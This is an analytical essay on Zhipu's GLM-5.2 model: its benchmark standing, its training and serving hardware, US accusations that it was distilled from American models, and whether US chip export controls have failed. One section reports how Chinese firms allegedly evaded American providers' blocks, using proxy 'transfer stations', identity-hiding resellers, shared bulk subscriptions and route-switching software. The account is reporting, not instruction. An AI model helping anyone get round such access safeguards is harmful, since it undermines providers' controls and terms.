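The shortage mostly affected Zhipu's ability to serve its users. Even before GLM-5 came out in February, the company had complained of having to use every chip to its limit. Within days of the launch, it was looking for outside companies to supply computing power, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). Users faced queues and slow answers even though Zhipu had limited sales of its coding plan and repeatedly expanded its clusters of Chinese chips.

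By August, Zhipu was reporting that it had run a week-long preview of a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators, at a cost per token comparable to that on Nvidia chips. These are the company's own claims about its service. The cost comparison depends on which Nvidia chip Zhipu had in mind, what it would have paid for one in China, and how long users waited for answers. The number of chips is plausible, since Huawei alone makes that many in a few weeks.

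Serving a model is much easier to move to such chips than training one, because Zhipu can put a separate copy of the model on each machine or small group of machines instead of joining all the accelerators into a single cluster. If a chip fails, only the copy running on it stops, and the software sends that copy's users to another. Different copies can run on different companies' chips. Engineers also have less code to adapt, because serving needs no gradients or optimiser.

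The Ascend's slower arithmetic also matters less here. To generate one token, a model the size of GLM-5.2 must read about 40 GB of active parameters from memory, at one byte each, and perform about 80 billion operations. A 910C's memory could supply those parameters 80 times a second, and an H100's 84 times. The 910C's processor could do the arithmetic more than 9,000 times a second, so with a single user it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory, as would the H100. In practice, a server handles many users together and reuses the parameters it has read, which makes arithmetic speed more important. But memory bandwidth often remains the limit, and the 910C's bandwidth almost matches the H100's.

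When a model reads a user's prompt, it processes many tokens at once, so the chip does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory than when the model writes an answer. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage, called prefill, where its slow memory is only a small drawback. A company can use 950PRs for prefill and chips with HBM to write the answers.

Half of Huawei's 2026 output is thus better suited to serving models than to training them. Each Chinese chip that takes over some of Zhipu's serving can free an Nvidia chip for training, so Zhipu may still rely on Nvidia even as it uses more Chinese chips.

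## How strong is GLM-5.2, and where does its strength come from?

GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when Zhipu released it, but it was about six months behind the best American models. Part of its strength came from Zhipu's own training, and part from methods that DeepSeek had published. US agencies also accuse Zhipu of training on American models' outputs. If they are right, GLM-5.2 depended indirectly on American chips, whatever hardware Zhipu trained it on.

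### The results of June 2026

Most articles quoted GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work. The next-best open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Shen reported that no Chinese model had previously ranked in the world's top three on a major benchmark.

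The table shows this and other results from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* and Tom's Hardware. The figures for SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and PostTrainBench are percentages. A dash means neither article gives a score.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Nine tests of reasoning, coding and office work | 51 | 56 | 55 | – |
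| SWE-bench Pro | Solve problems in real software projects | 62.1 | – | 58.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish jobs by typing commands into a computer | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | – |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by training them | 34.3 | 34.1 | – | 30.7 |
| AA-Briefcase | Produce business documents from thousands of scattered inputs | 1,266 | 1,356 | – | 1,587 |

AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time. GLM-5.2 cost $2.40 per task, against $31 for Fable 5.

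Small differences between scores mean little, because results depend on how the tester sets up the model. For example, Artificial Analysis measured 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three points below the score in the table.

### The US government's assessment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published the results of its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged the model's overall ability to be similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cybersecurity skills to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months in cybersecurity.

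To compare models that had not all taken the same tests, CAISI borrowed a statistical method from the marking of human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which for overall ability came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

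The individual scores, in per cent, show that the gap varied greatly between subjects. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics for schools | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
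| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test was too easy to separate the models. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 had beaten it on SWE-bench Pro. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on its questions, as they could with a public test. *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects analysis of how Chinese companies keep pace, says it is common in the industry to buy training data for benchmarks on which a company is behind, but it still describes Zhipu's scores as genuine.

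CAISI's limit on tokens per task may also have lowered GLM-5.2's PortBench score, because the model uses a lot of tokens. CAISI is part of the US government, which has blacklisted Zhipu, and outsiders can't repeat the test because it is private. But CAISI reproduced Zhipu's own scores on two public benchmarks, so it probably ran the model correctly.

Zhipu rated its models more highly than CAISI did. The GLM-5.2 launch post placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In February, the GLM-5 report had called GLM-5 comparable to GPT-5.2, but CAISI found that level only in GLM-5.2, four months later.

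Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, also rated the model more highly than CAISI did. In their tests, it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In ExploitBench, the model starts from a known vulnerability and has to build an attack, so GLM-5.2 may have been better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

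Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the overall lag, though it may have been longer in some kinds of programming. GLM-5.2 was the best model that anyone could download, but not the best model overall.

### Zhipu's position in December 2026

No known independent scores compare Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, with the current leading American models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November to subscribers of its coding plan and users of several programming tools. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (Luo, 2026) reported that Zhipu planned to publish the weights and, after a safety assessment, open the API, which testers normally use to run a model.

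GLM-5.4 is a "loop transformer", which runs some of its layers several times on each token, while an ordinary model runs each layer once. This adds computation for reasoning but no parameters. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 is as intelligent as a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but that is hard to check without test scores. The company also warned that the model tends to think for a very long time, which it said improves the results. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) adds that the model can understand images.

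The evidence from August about GLM-5.3 is better. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* on DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks on Code Bench, Zhipu's own programming test. Opus 4.8 completed 29.5%, and Fable 5, which had come out two months before GLM-5.3, completed 39.5%. Interconnects described GLM-5.3 as probably narrower than Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol, so its strength in programming might not extend to other work.

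Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, so Zhipu is probably still some months behind. Its next major upgrade is GLM-5.5. Lü (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Zhipu's management expected to release it in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base model. Five days later, EconoTimes reported that it might not arrive until 2027.

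### Getting more from each operation

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* says new architecture and better engineering reduced the computation the model needs. This is partly right. Zhipu's mixture-of-experts design let it make the model much larger with little extra computation per token. GLM-4.5, the previous generation, had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters in total but only a quarter more active ones.

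Another saving came from DeepSeek's published work on sparse attention. With ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In DeepSeek's method, an indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the full calculation. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is less than 2% of the earlier tokens.

The GLM-5 report gives a 1.5- to 2-fold reduction in attention computation for long sequences. The reduction isn't larger partly because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Zhipu reduced that work in GLM-5.2 by having four layers share one search.

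Zhipu tested alternatives that needed less computation on a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model. In one, half the layers could use only nearby tokens. After further training, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 75 to 45 for texts of 128,000 tokens. When Zhipu tried DeepSeek's method on another small model, the score fell by less than half a point.

Because DeepSeek had already worked out the method, Zhipu could adopt it with about 2% of the training tokens DeepSeek had used to adapt its own model. Zhipu switched late in pre-training, so the savings were mostly in reinforcement learning and in serving users.

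GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the Intelligence Index, and efficiency doesn't explain the gain. The two models are the same size, but GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task instead of 26,000, and the cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.46. Its factual knowledge hardly improved, with accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test rising only from 24.2% to 25.1%, but its score on CritPt, which tests scientific reasoning, rose 16 points to 21%. This pattern suggests that Zhipu had mainly taught the model to reason and work for longer, which it could have done through reinforcement learning, training on the work of stronger models, or both.

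### The accusation of distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many tasks, stores the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. The answers may include reasoning or the steps an AI agent took, so the second model can also learn how to approach a problem. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes this as a cheap way to improve a weaker model.

American companies complained about the practice in February 2026. Anthropic said Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, but not Zhipu, among the companies OpenAI and Anthropic had accused. In June, Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation.

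On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Zhipu and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

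The agencies allege that the companies got around American providers' block on users in China by sending requests through proxies called "transfer stations" or through resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

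The description of the methods is detailed but gives outsiders little to check. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models the companies targeted and the skills they wanted, but no accounts or sample exchanges. Zhipu appears under "Other companies". The agencies may have good evidence from intelligence or from the American providers, but readers can't verify that.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that developers often distil models for legitimate purposes, and that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own use of copyrighted work. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its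 scale and to companies evading restrictions and breaking the providers' terms of use.

### How much could Zhipu have gained?

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. For Zhipu, the amounts suggest that distillation could have been important in post-training but could not have replaced pre-training. Ten billion tokens would be 0.035% of the 28.5 trillion in GLM-5's pre-training. GPT-5.5 came out after GLM-5, so Zhipu could only have used its answers in later training, for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

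A small amount of text can still be valuable in post-training, because it can give Zhipu worked solutions that its own model might have been unable to produce. At Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000, about 1% of Mostaque's estimate of GLM-5.2's training cost.

An engineer writes in *There’s a big misconception about how GLM 5.2 was trained* that Zhipu did distil Claude and GPT-5.5, but only to solve the "cold start" problem in reinforcement learning, where a model that never completes a task earns no rewards to learn from. After training on a stronger model's solutions, it may succeed occasionally and can then improve through its own attempts. If the engineer is right, most of GLM-5.2's improvement came from computing that Zhipu paid for, but distilling the American models allowed that improvement to begin.

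### Choosing problems with American models

Zhipu has acknowledged a more limited use of American models. The GLM-5 report says that for reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, Zhipu kept problems that its older model GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger "teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

This saved computing because of the way GLM-5 learned. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and a grader marked each attempt right or wrong. The software then worked out an "advantage" for each attempt, which determined whether the model should become more or less likely to repeat it:

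advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Many problems that GLM-4.7 couldn't solve must have been impossible or had a wrong answer attached, and the American models helped Zhipu remove them.

The American models only helped to decide which problems GLM-5 practised on, and it learned from its own attempts. In distillation, it would have learned to imitate their answers, which would have given Zhipu much more information. Here, Zhipu perhaps learned only whether a problem was solvable. The report doesn't say that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on the answers, although the word "teacher" may give that impression.

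Zhipu also used a form of distillation in which the teachers were earlier versions of GLM-5 itself. Training a model on one skill after another can weaken the skills it learned first. In the last stage, GLM-5 therefore wrote answers while an earlier version calculated how likely it would have been to choose each token. The advantage of a token was:

log(probability from the earlier version / probability from the current model)

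The training made a token more likely if the earlier version gave it a higher probability than the current model did. Zhipu could do this because it had full access to both versions. The passage is not an admission that Zhipu copied American models.

Other parts of the report don't rule out that Zhipu trained on the outputs of American models. Zhipu says it filtered AI-generated text out of its mathematics and science data for pre-training. But in later stages it increased the share of "synthetic agent trajectories", artificial records of an agent working through a task. It doesn't name the models that produced them.

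### The hardware behind the teachers

If Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude, some of the computing behind the model's ability took place on American chips. OpenAI trains its models mainly on Nvidia hardware, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Both companies spent heavily to build models that could solve the tasks, and Zhipu would have obtained the solutions for very little money.

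An all-Huawei training run would still have been a major technical achievement, because the chips would have had to do the same arithmetic wherever the training text came from. But it would not show that Zhipu could have built an equally good model without American models and the chips behind them. Even if Zhipu did no distillation, it used GPT-5.2 and Gemini to choose problems, so the GLM-5 family's development depended at least partly on American hardware.

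## Does GLM-5.2 show that the export controls have failed?

GLM-5.2 shows that the export controls have failed only if the United States meant them to stop Chinese companies from building a model this good. The officials who introduced the controls in 2022 mainly had other stated aims, which were to keep advanced chips from China's military and to stay as far ahead as possible in chipmaking. GLM-5.2 is weak evidence of whether the controls have achieved those aims, whichever chips Zhipu used. The reported delay of Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, is more useful for judging what the controls can do, but the claim comes from unnamed sources.

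### What were the controls for?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS head Alan Estevez said he wanted to keep sensitive technologies from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". BIS was worried about uses including weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses.

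Three weeks later Estevez explained the rules at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he insisted that they were purely about national security, not the "economic destruction of China". Asked whether he weighed the wider damage to China's economy, he replied that national security would override it. He also said that BIS was restricting chipmaking machines and their parts to keep Chinese factories from reaching the most advanced processes, while leaving them free to make simpler chips for cars and washing machines.

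Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a broader aim that September. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Because this aim concerns the chips themselves, Huawei's expected output for 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, matters more for judging it than GLM-5.2's test scores. It is also hard to show that the controls failed to meet this aim, because nobody knows how large a lead was possible.

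None of these statements was about chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after Estevez's talk. Luke James's claim in Tom's Hardware that the controls were designed to keep a result like GLM-5.2 out of reach is his own interpretation, though not an unreasonable one. The rules apply to every customer in China, including companies with no military business, and CNAS's commentary *The Illusion of Controls* (January 2023) described them as designed to "freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

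Officials' aims have also shifted. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, said in Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) that Sullivan had become more moderate and more realistic about what the United States could do. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China.

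In December 2025, the Trump administration added an aim that partly contradicts the earlier ones when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that this would keep China dependent on American technology and hold back its own chip industry, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Trump's preemption executive order*.

| Possible aim | The controls have failed if | What GLM-5.2 can show |
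|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China's military | The military gets the chips it needs anyway | Almost nothing, because it is a commercial model |
| Keep China behind in chipmaking | China makes advanced chips in large numbers | A little, if Zhipu used Ascend |
| Stop Chinese companies from building advanced models | One of them releases such a model | A good deal, whichever chips Zhipu used |
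| Slow those companies down and limit how many models they can train and serve | They would have done no better without the controls | Very little |
| Keep China dependent on American chips | Chinese developers prefer Chinese chips when they have a choice | A little, if Zhipu used Ascend by choice |

### If Zhipu used only Ascend chips

If GLM-5.2 was trained entirely on Ascend chips, the controls did not prevent a training run of roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. That would be less surprising than the press reports suggested, because Huawei had trained a model of almost the same size on Ascends by May 2025. The news would be that Zhipu, a company on the Entity List, had done so without Huawei's inside knowledge of the chips and had turned the model into a popular product.

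The controls might still have slowed Zhipu down. At the utilisation rates assumed earlier, pre-training on 10,000 cards would have taken about two months longer with Ascend 910Bs than with H800s, though Zhipu could have shortened the delay by using more cards. The extra computing cost may have been small. If both chips rented for the same price per operation, the Ascend run would have cost about a sixth more, an extra $1 million to $3 million. Rewriting software and repeating failed runs could have cost much more, but Zhipu has published nothing about either.

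It would also matter where the Ascends came from. Estevez had said at CNAS that a Chinese company could no longer design an advanced chip, have TSMC make it and get it back. But Huawei got TSMC dies through an intermediary, so a training run done entirely on Ascends in 2025 would have resulted partly from a failure to enforce the 2022 rules.

Estevez also said that stopping American companies from selling something "ubiquitous in the world" achieves nothing. That would apply to AI chips only if Ascends were plentiful, and one company getting 15,000 of them for one model doesn't show that they are.

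### If Zhipu used Nvidia chips

In this case, GLM-5.2 would not be evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. It would be slight evidence that they can't, because Zhipu would have chosen Nvidia despite having political and legal reasons to prefer Ascend.

What GLM-5.2 would show about the export controls depends on how Zhipu got the chips. If Zhipu used H800s bought before October 2023, the model would show that BIS's first rule was too loose, a problem BIS corrected a year after issuing it. Those H800s would help Zhipu less as its models grew. Suppose GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, needs four times as much computation as GLM-5. A cluster of 10,000 H800s that could pre-train GLM-5 in 23 days would then need three months to pre-train GLM-5.5.

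If Zhipu rented chips abroad, it probably broke no rule. Only smuggled chips would point to a failure of enforcement. The remedy for that would be more inspectors and investigators, rather than new rules, which would do little. The Hopper trace in one of Zhipu's models fits all three possibilities.

### If Zhipu used both

Zhipu could have pre-trained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips and done some of the later training on Ascends. In that case, GLM-5 would not be evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for pre-training, the largest job, though it would still show that Ascends can take over part of the work. The questions about loopholes would also remain.

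The opposite split, with pre-training on Ascends and only reinforcement learning on Nvidia chips, would be more awkward for defenders of the controls, because the rules would have failed to prevent the most demanding stage. Zhipu might have needed only a few hundred or a few thousand Nvidia chips, which could have been left over from lawful purchases. James's main conclusion would then be nearly right, although the claim that the model was trained "entirely" on Ascend would be false.

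Some conclusions don't depend on which chips Zhipu used. A blacklisted company released a model about six months behind the best American ones, so the controls failed if they were meant to make that impossible. Controls on training chips also didn't prevent China's military from downloading GLM-5.2, as anyone can, and running it on Chinese hardware.

### Did the controls build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had given Chinese competitors energy and government support. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but his argument is serious. The controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor, and each customer who switched to Ascend gave Huawei money and a chance to find faults in its software.

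Huang spoke a year before GLM-5.2 came out, so his argument doesn't depend on it. Critics who do cite the model make a weaker case. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) concluded that the model's reliance on Huawei processors directly challenged the US restrictions. The article gives no source for its claim about the chips, and it counts the Chinese models MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among "leading American systems".

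The main objection to Huang's argument is that Huawei was selling AI chips before the controls began, and Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal several years earlier. Huawei's problem now is supply, mainly of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts. So Huang is probably right that the controls on chips brought Huawei customers, but the controls on memory and machinery limit how many of them it can supply.

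### Is computing still scarce in China?

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, judges the controls by how much computing power each country can produce. By that standard they are working, since he expects Huawei's share to keep falling relative to Nvidia's.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that the top Chinese models were several months or more behind and that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, were short of computing power. But he attributed the shortage to limited capital as well as to the controls. Money has probably become less of a problem for Zhipu since it listed its shares in January. If it is still short of computing power, the controls probably explain more of the shortage than they did a year ago.

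After GLM-5.2 came out, others made the same point about Chinese companies in general. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked both the most advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier.

A chip shortage matters less if Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could undercut the chip controls. A strong model is then poor evidence of how many chips its developer has, because a company with few chips might use distillation to match the test scores of one with plenty. Distillation doesn't help a company run its models for customers, though, and Zhipu was already short of chips for that in February.

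The chip shortage in China also doesn't stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic OpenAI* reports that by early July, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Because the weights are public, a company in Europe or the United States can run GLM-5.2 on its own Nvidia chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that America could lose the competition for users worldwide even while its best models stay narrowly ahead. The export controls were never aimed at that competition, so GLM-5.2's popularity is a poor measure of whether they have worked.

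### Are loopholes the main weakness?

Another view is that the controls are sound in principle but let too many chips through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman believe that restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and CBS News found Chinese-owned buyers in California. BIS has never had many people to stop this. In 2022 Estevez said he had one export control officer in Beijing and about 200 agents in all. He stressed that the FBI, the intelligence agencies and allied governments helped them, but said he could use more resources.

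People who hold this view can argue that nobody has yet tested the controls properly. If Zhipu trained on rented or smuggled chips, GLM-5.2 shows what a Chinese company can do with American hardware, and the right response is to cut off that supply. BIS took a step in this direction in November 2026 when it restricted rentals abroad.

Closing the gaps would tighten access, however, and EconoTimes points out that this may encourage Chinese developers to invest in domestic chips and more efficient methods, which in time could reduce Nvidia's sales. Supporters can also blame only so much on enforcement. If the controls work only when officials know who is using every large data centre in the world, critics can fairly count the difficulty of finding out as a flaw in the policy itself.

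### Would sales of older chips keep China dependent?

Lutnick's argument is about software as much as chips. Engineers who work with CUDA every day have less reason to learn Huawei's tools, so Huawei gets fewer orders and fewer bug reports. DeepSeek's experience partly supports his argument, since the company reportedly went back to Nvidia after failing to train R2 on Ascend.

AI Safety Newsletter reports two objections. Analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that the H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and would let Chinese labs train frontier models on nearly equal terms with American labs. Critics at the conservative Heritage Foundation doubted the theory of dependence. They expected China's chip industry to keep growing regardless of what Nvidia sold, while the imported chips improved China's AI.

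The policy has barely been tested, because few H200s reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping them. China's slow approvals suggest another problem. Chinese developers may want Nvidia's chips, but Beijing can decide how many they get and has little reason to let them become dependent on them. GLM-5.2 can't settle the argument, because the licensing rules bar H200 sales to Zhipu.

### What David Sacks said about GLM-5.2

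David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, is the best-known political figure to draw a lesson from GLM-5.2. In June he put the American lead over China at six to nine months, Axios reported. Later that month, he said on the *All-In* podcast that GLM-5.2 was "just a tick below" Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.5.

Sacks was comparing GLM-5.2 with the models "currently available" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government's order had taken Fable 5 off the market. His comparison was therefore consistent with believing that the best American models were still six months ahead, but The Next Web treated it as a sudden admission of rough parity.

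Sacks drew a lesson about American regulation. According to The Standard, he said on the podcast that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that he warned against limiting access to American models after the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, he criticised bans on new data centres and the idea that federal agencies should approve models before release, and called for a "pro-export" policy. "Pro-export" suggests that he would also like looser rules on chips, but he isn't known to have argued that GLM-5.2 proved the existing rules had failed.

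No member of Congress is known to have commented on GLM-5.2 or the chips behind it. The House's remote access bill is about rented computing in general.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

EconoTimes reported that GLM-5.5 might slip to 2027 but named no source. The story came from Reuters, which had published it two days earlier, on 26 November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times' version of the Reuters story, cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who say that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date.

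Only one of them explained the delay, blaming it partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The person said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new limits on computing could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

BIS's rule took effect on 19 November. If GLM-5.5 was still in training a week later, Zhipu would almost certainly have missed a November release even without the rule. The rule could explain only the further slip from December into 2027, which is still a forecast. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed Zhipu down by making their models harder to copy.

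If the forecast is right, Zhipu still needed foreign computing in late 2026, even though it had finished a one-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips that summer, and the United States can delay a leading Chinese developer by restricting rentals. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A rental just below the threshold gives a company about 750 H100s, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. At 35% utilisation, these chips would need about ten months to pre-train GLM-5, and more than three years to pre-train GLM-5.5 if it takes four times as much computation.

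Zhipu is a listed company, and someone close to it might prefer to blame Washington for a delay caused more by the difficulty of training a model four times as large. The account of the delay would also be weaker if the model arrived in December after all. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told Elon Musk in June that the company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. If he was counting on GLM-5.5, a long delay would make Zhipu miss that target too.

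Moonshot may be a better test, because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that, according to the same sources, Chinese computing could not fill the gap. Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia.

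Moonshot has also rented more computing in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips, 陳 reports. It has started distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI's and Anthropic's become harder to use. The new limits appear to be slowing Moonshot, as McGuire would expect, and sending it towards Chinese chipmakers, as Huang would expect, which supports both sides of the argument about Huawei.

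Suppliers also reacted quickly. Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 had fallen by 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, though AI shares were also falling that month and other buyers may have become more cautious.

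### Why one model can't settle the question

GLM-5.2 alone can't show how the controls affected Zhipu, because that depends on when Zhipu would have released a similar model without them. If it would have been three months behind the American companies instead of six, the controls delayed it by three months. If it would have been six months behind anyway, they didn't delay it at all.

The controls are also only one of many influences on that gap. Zhipu's progress depended on its engineers, its money, DeepSeek's published research and possibly distillation (training on American models' answers). Distillation may itself be a response to the controls. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, describes it as a way to offset the tightening limits on chips.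 If that's right, the controls both reduced Zhipu's computing power and encouraged it to need less, and the gap in June reflects both effects.

People also pay more attention to successes. GLM-5.2 became famous because it worked, while DeepSeek's R2 never appeared, and outsiders don't hear about models that companies decided not to train for lack of chips. If the controls mainly reduce the number of attempts, their effect will be hard to see in the best model of the year.

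Comparisons between companies would be more informative. The November rule should delay Moonshot more than a developer that trains on chips in China. If both fall behind by the same amount, something else is probably responsible, perhaps the safeguards against distillation, which were also tightening that autumn.
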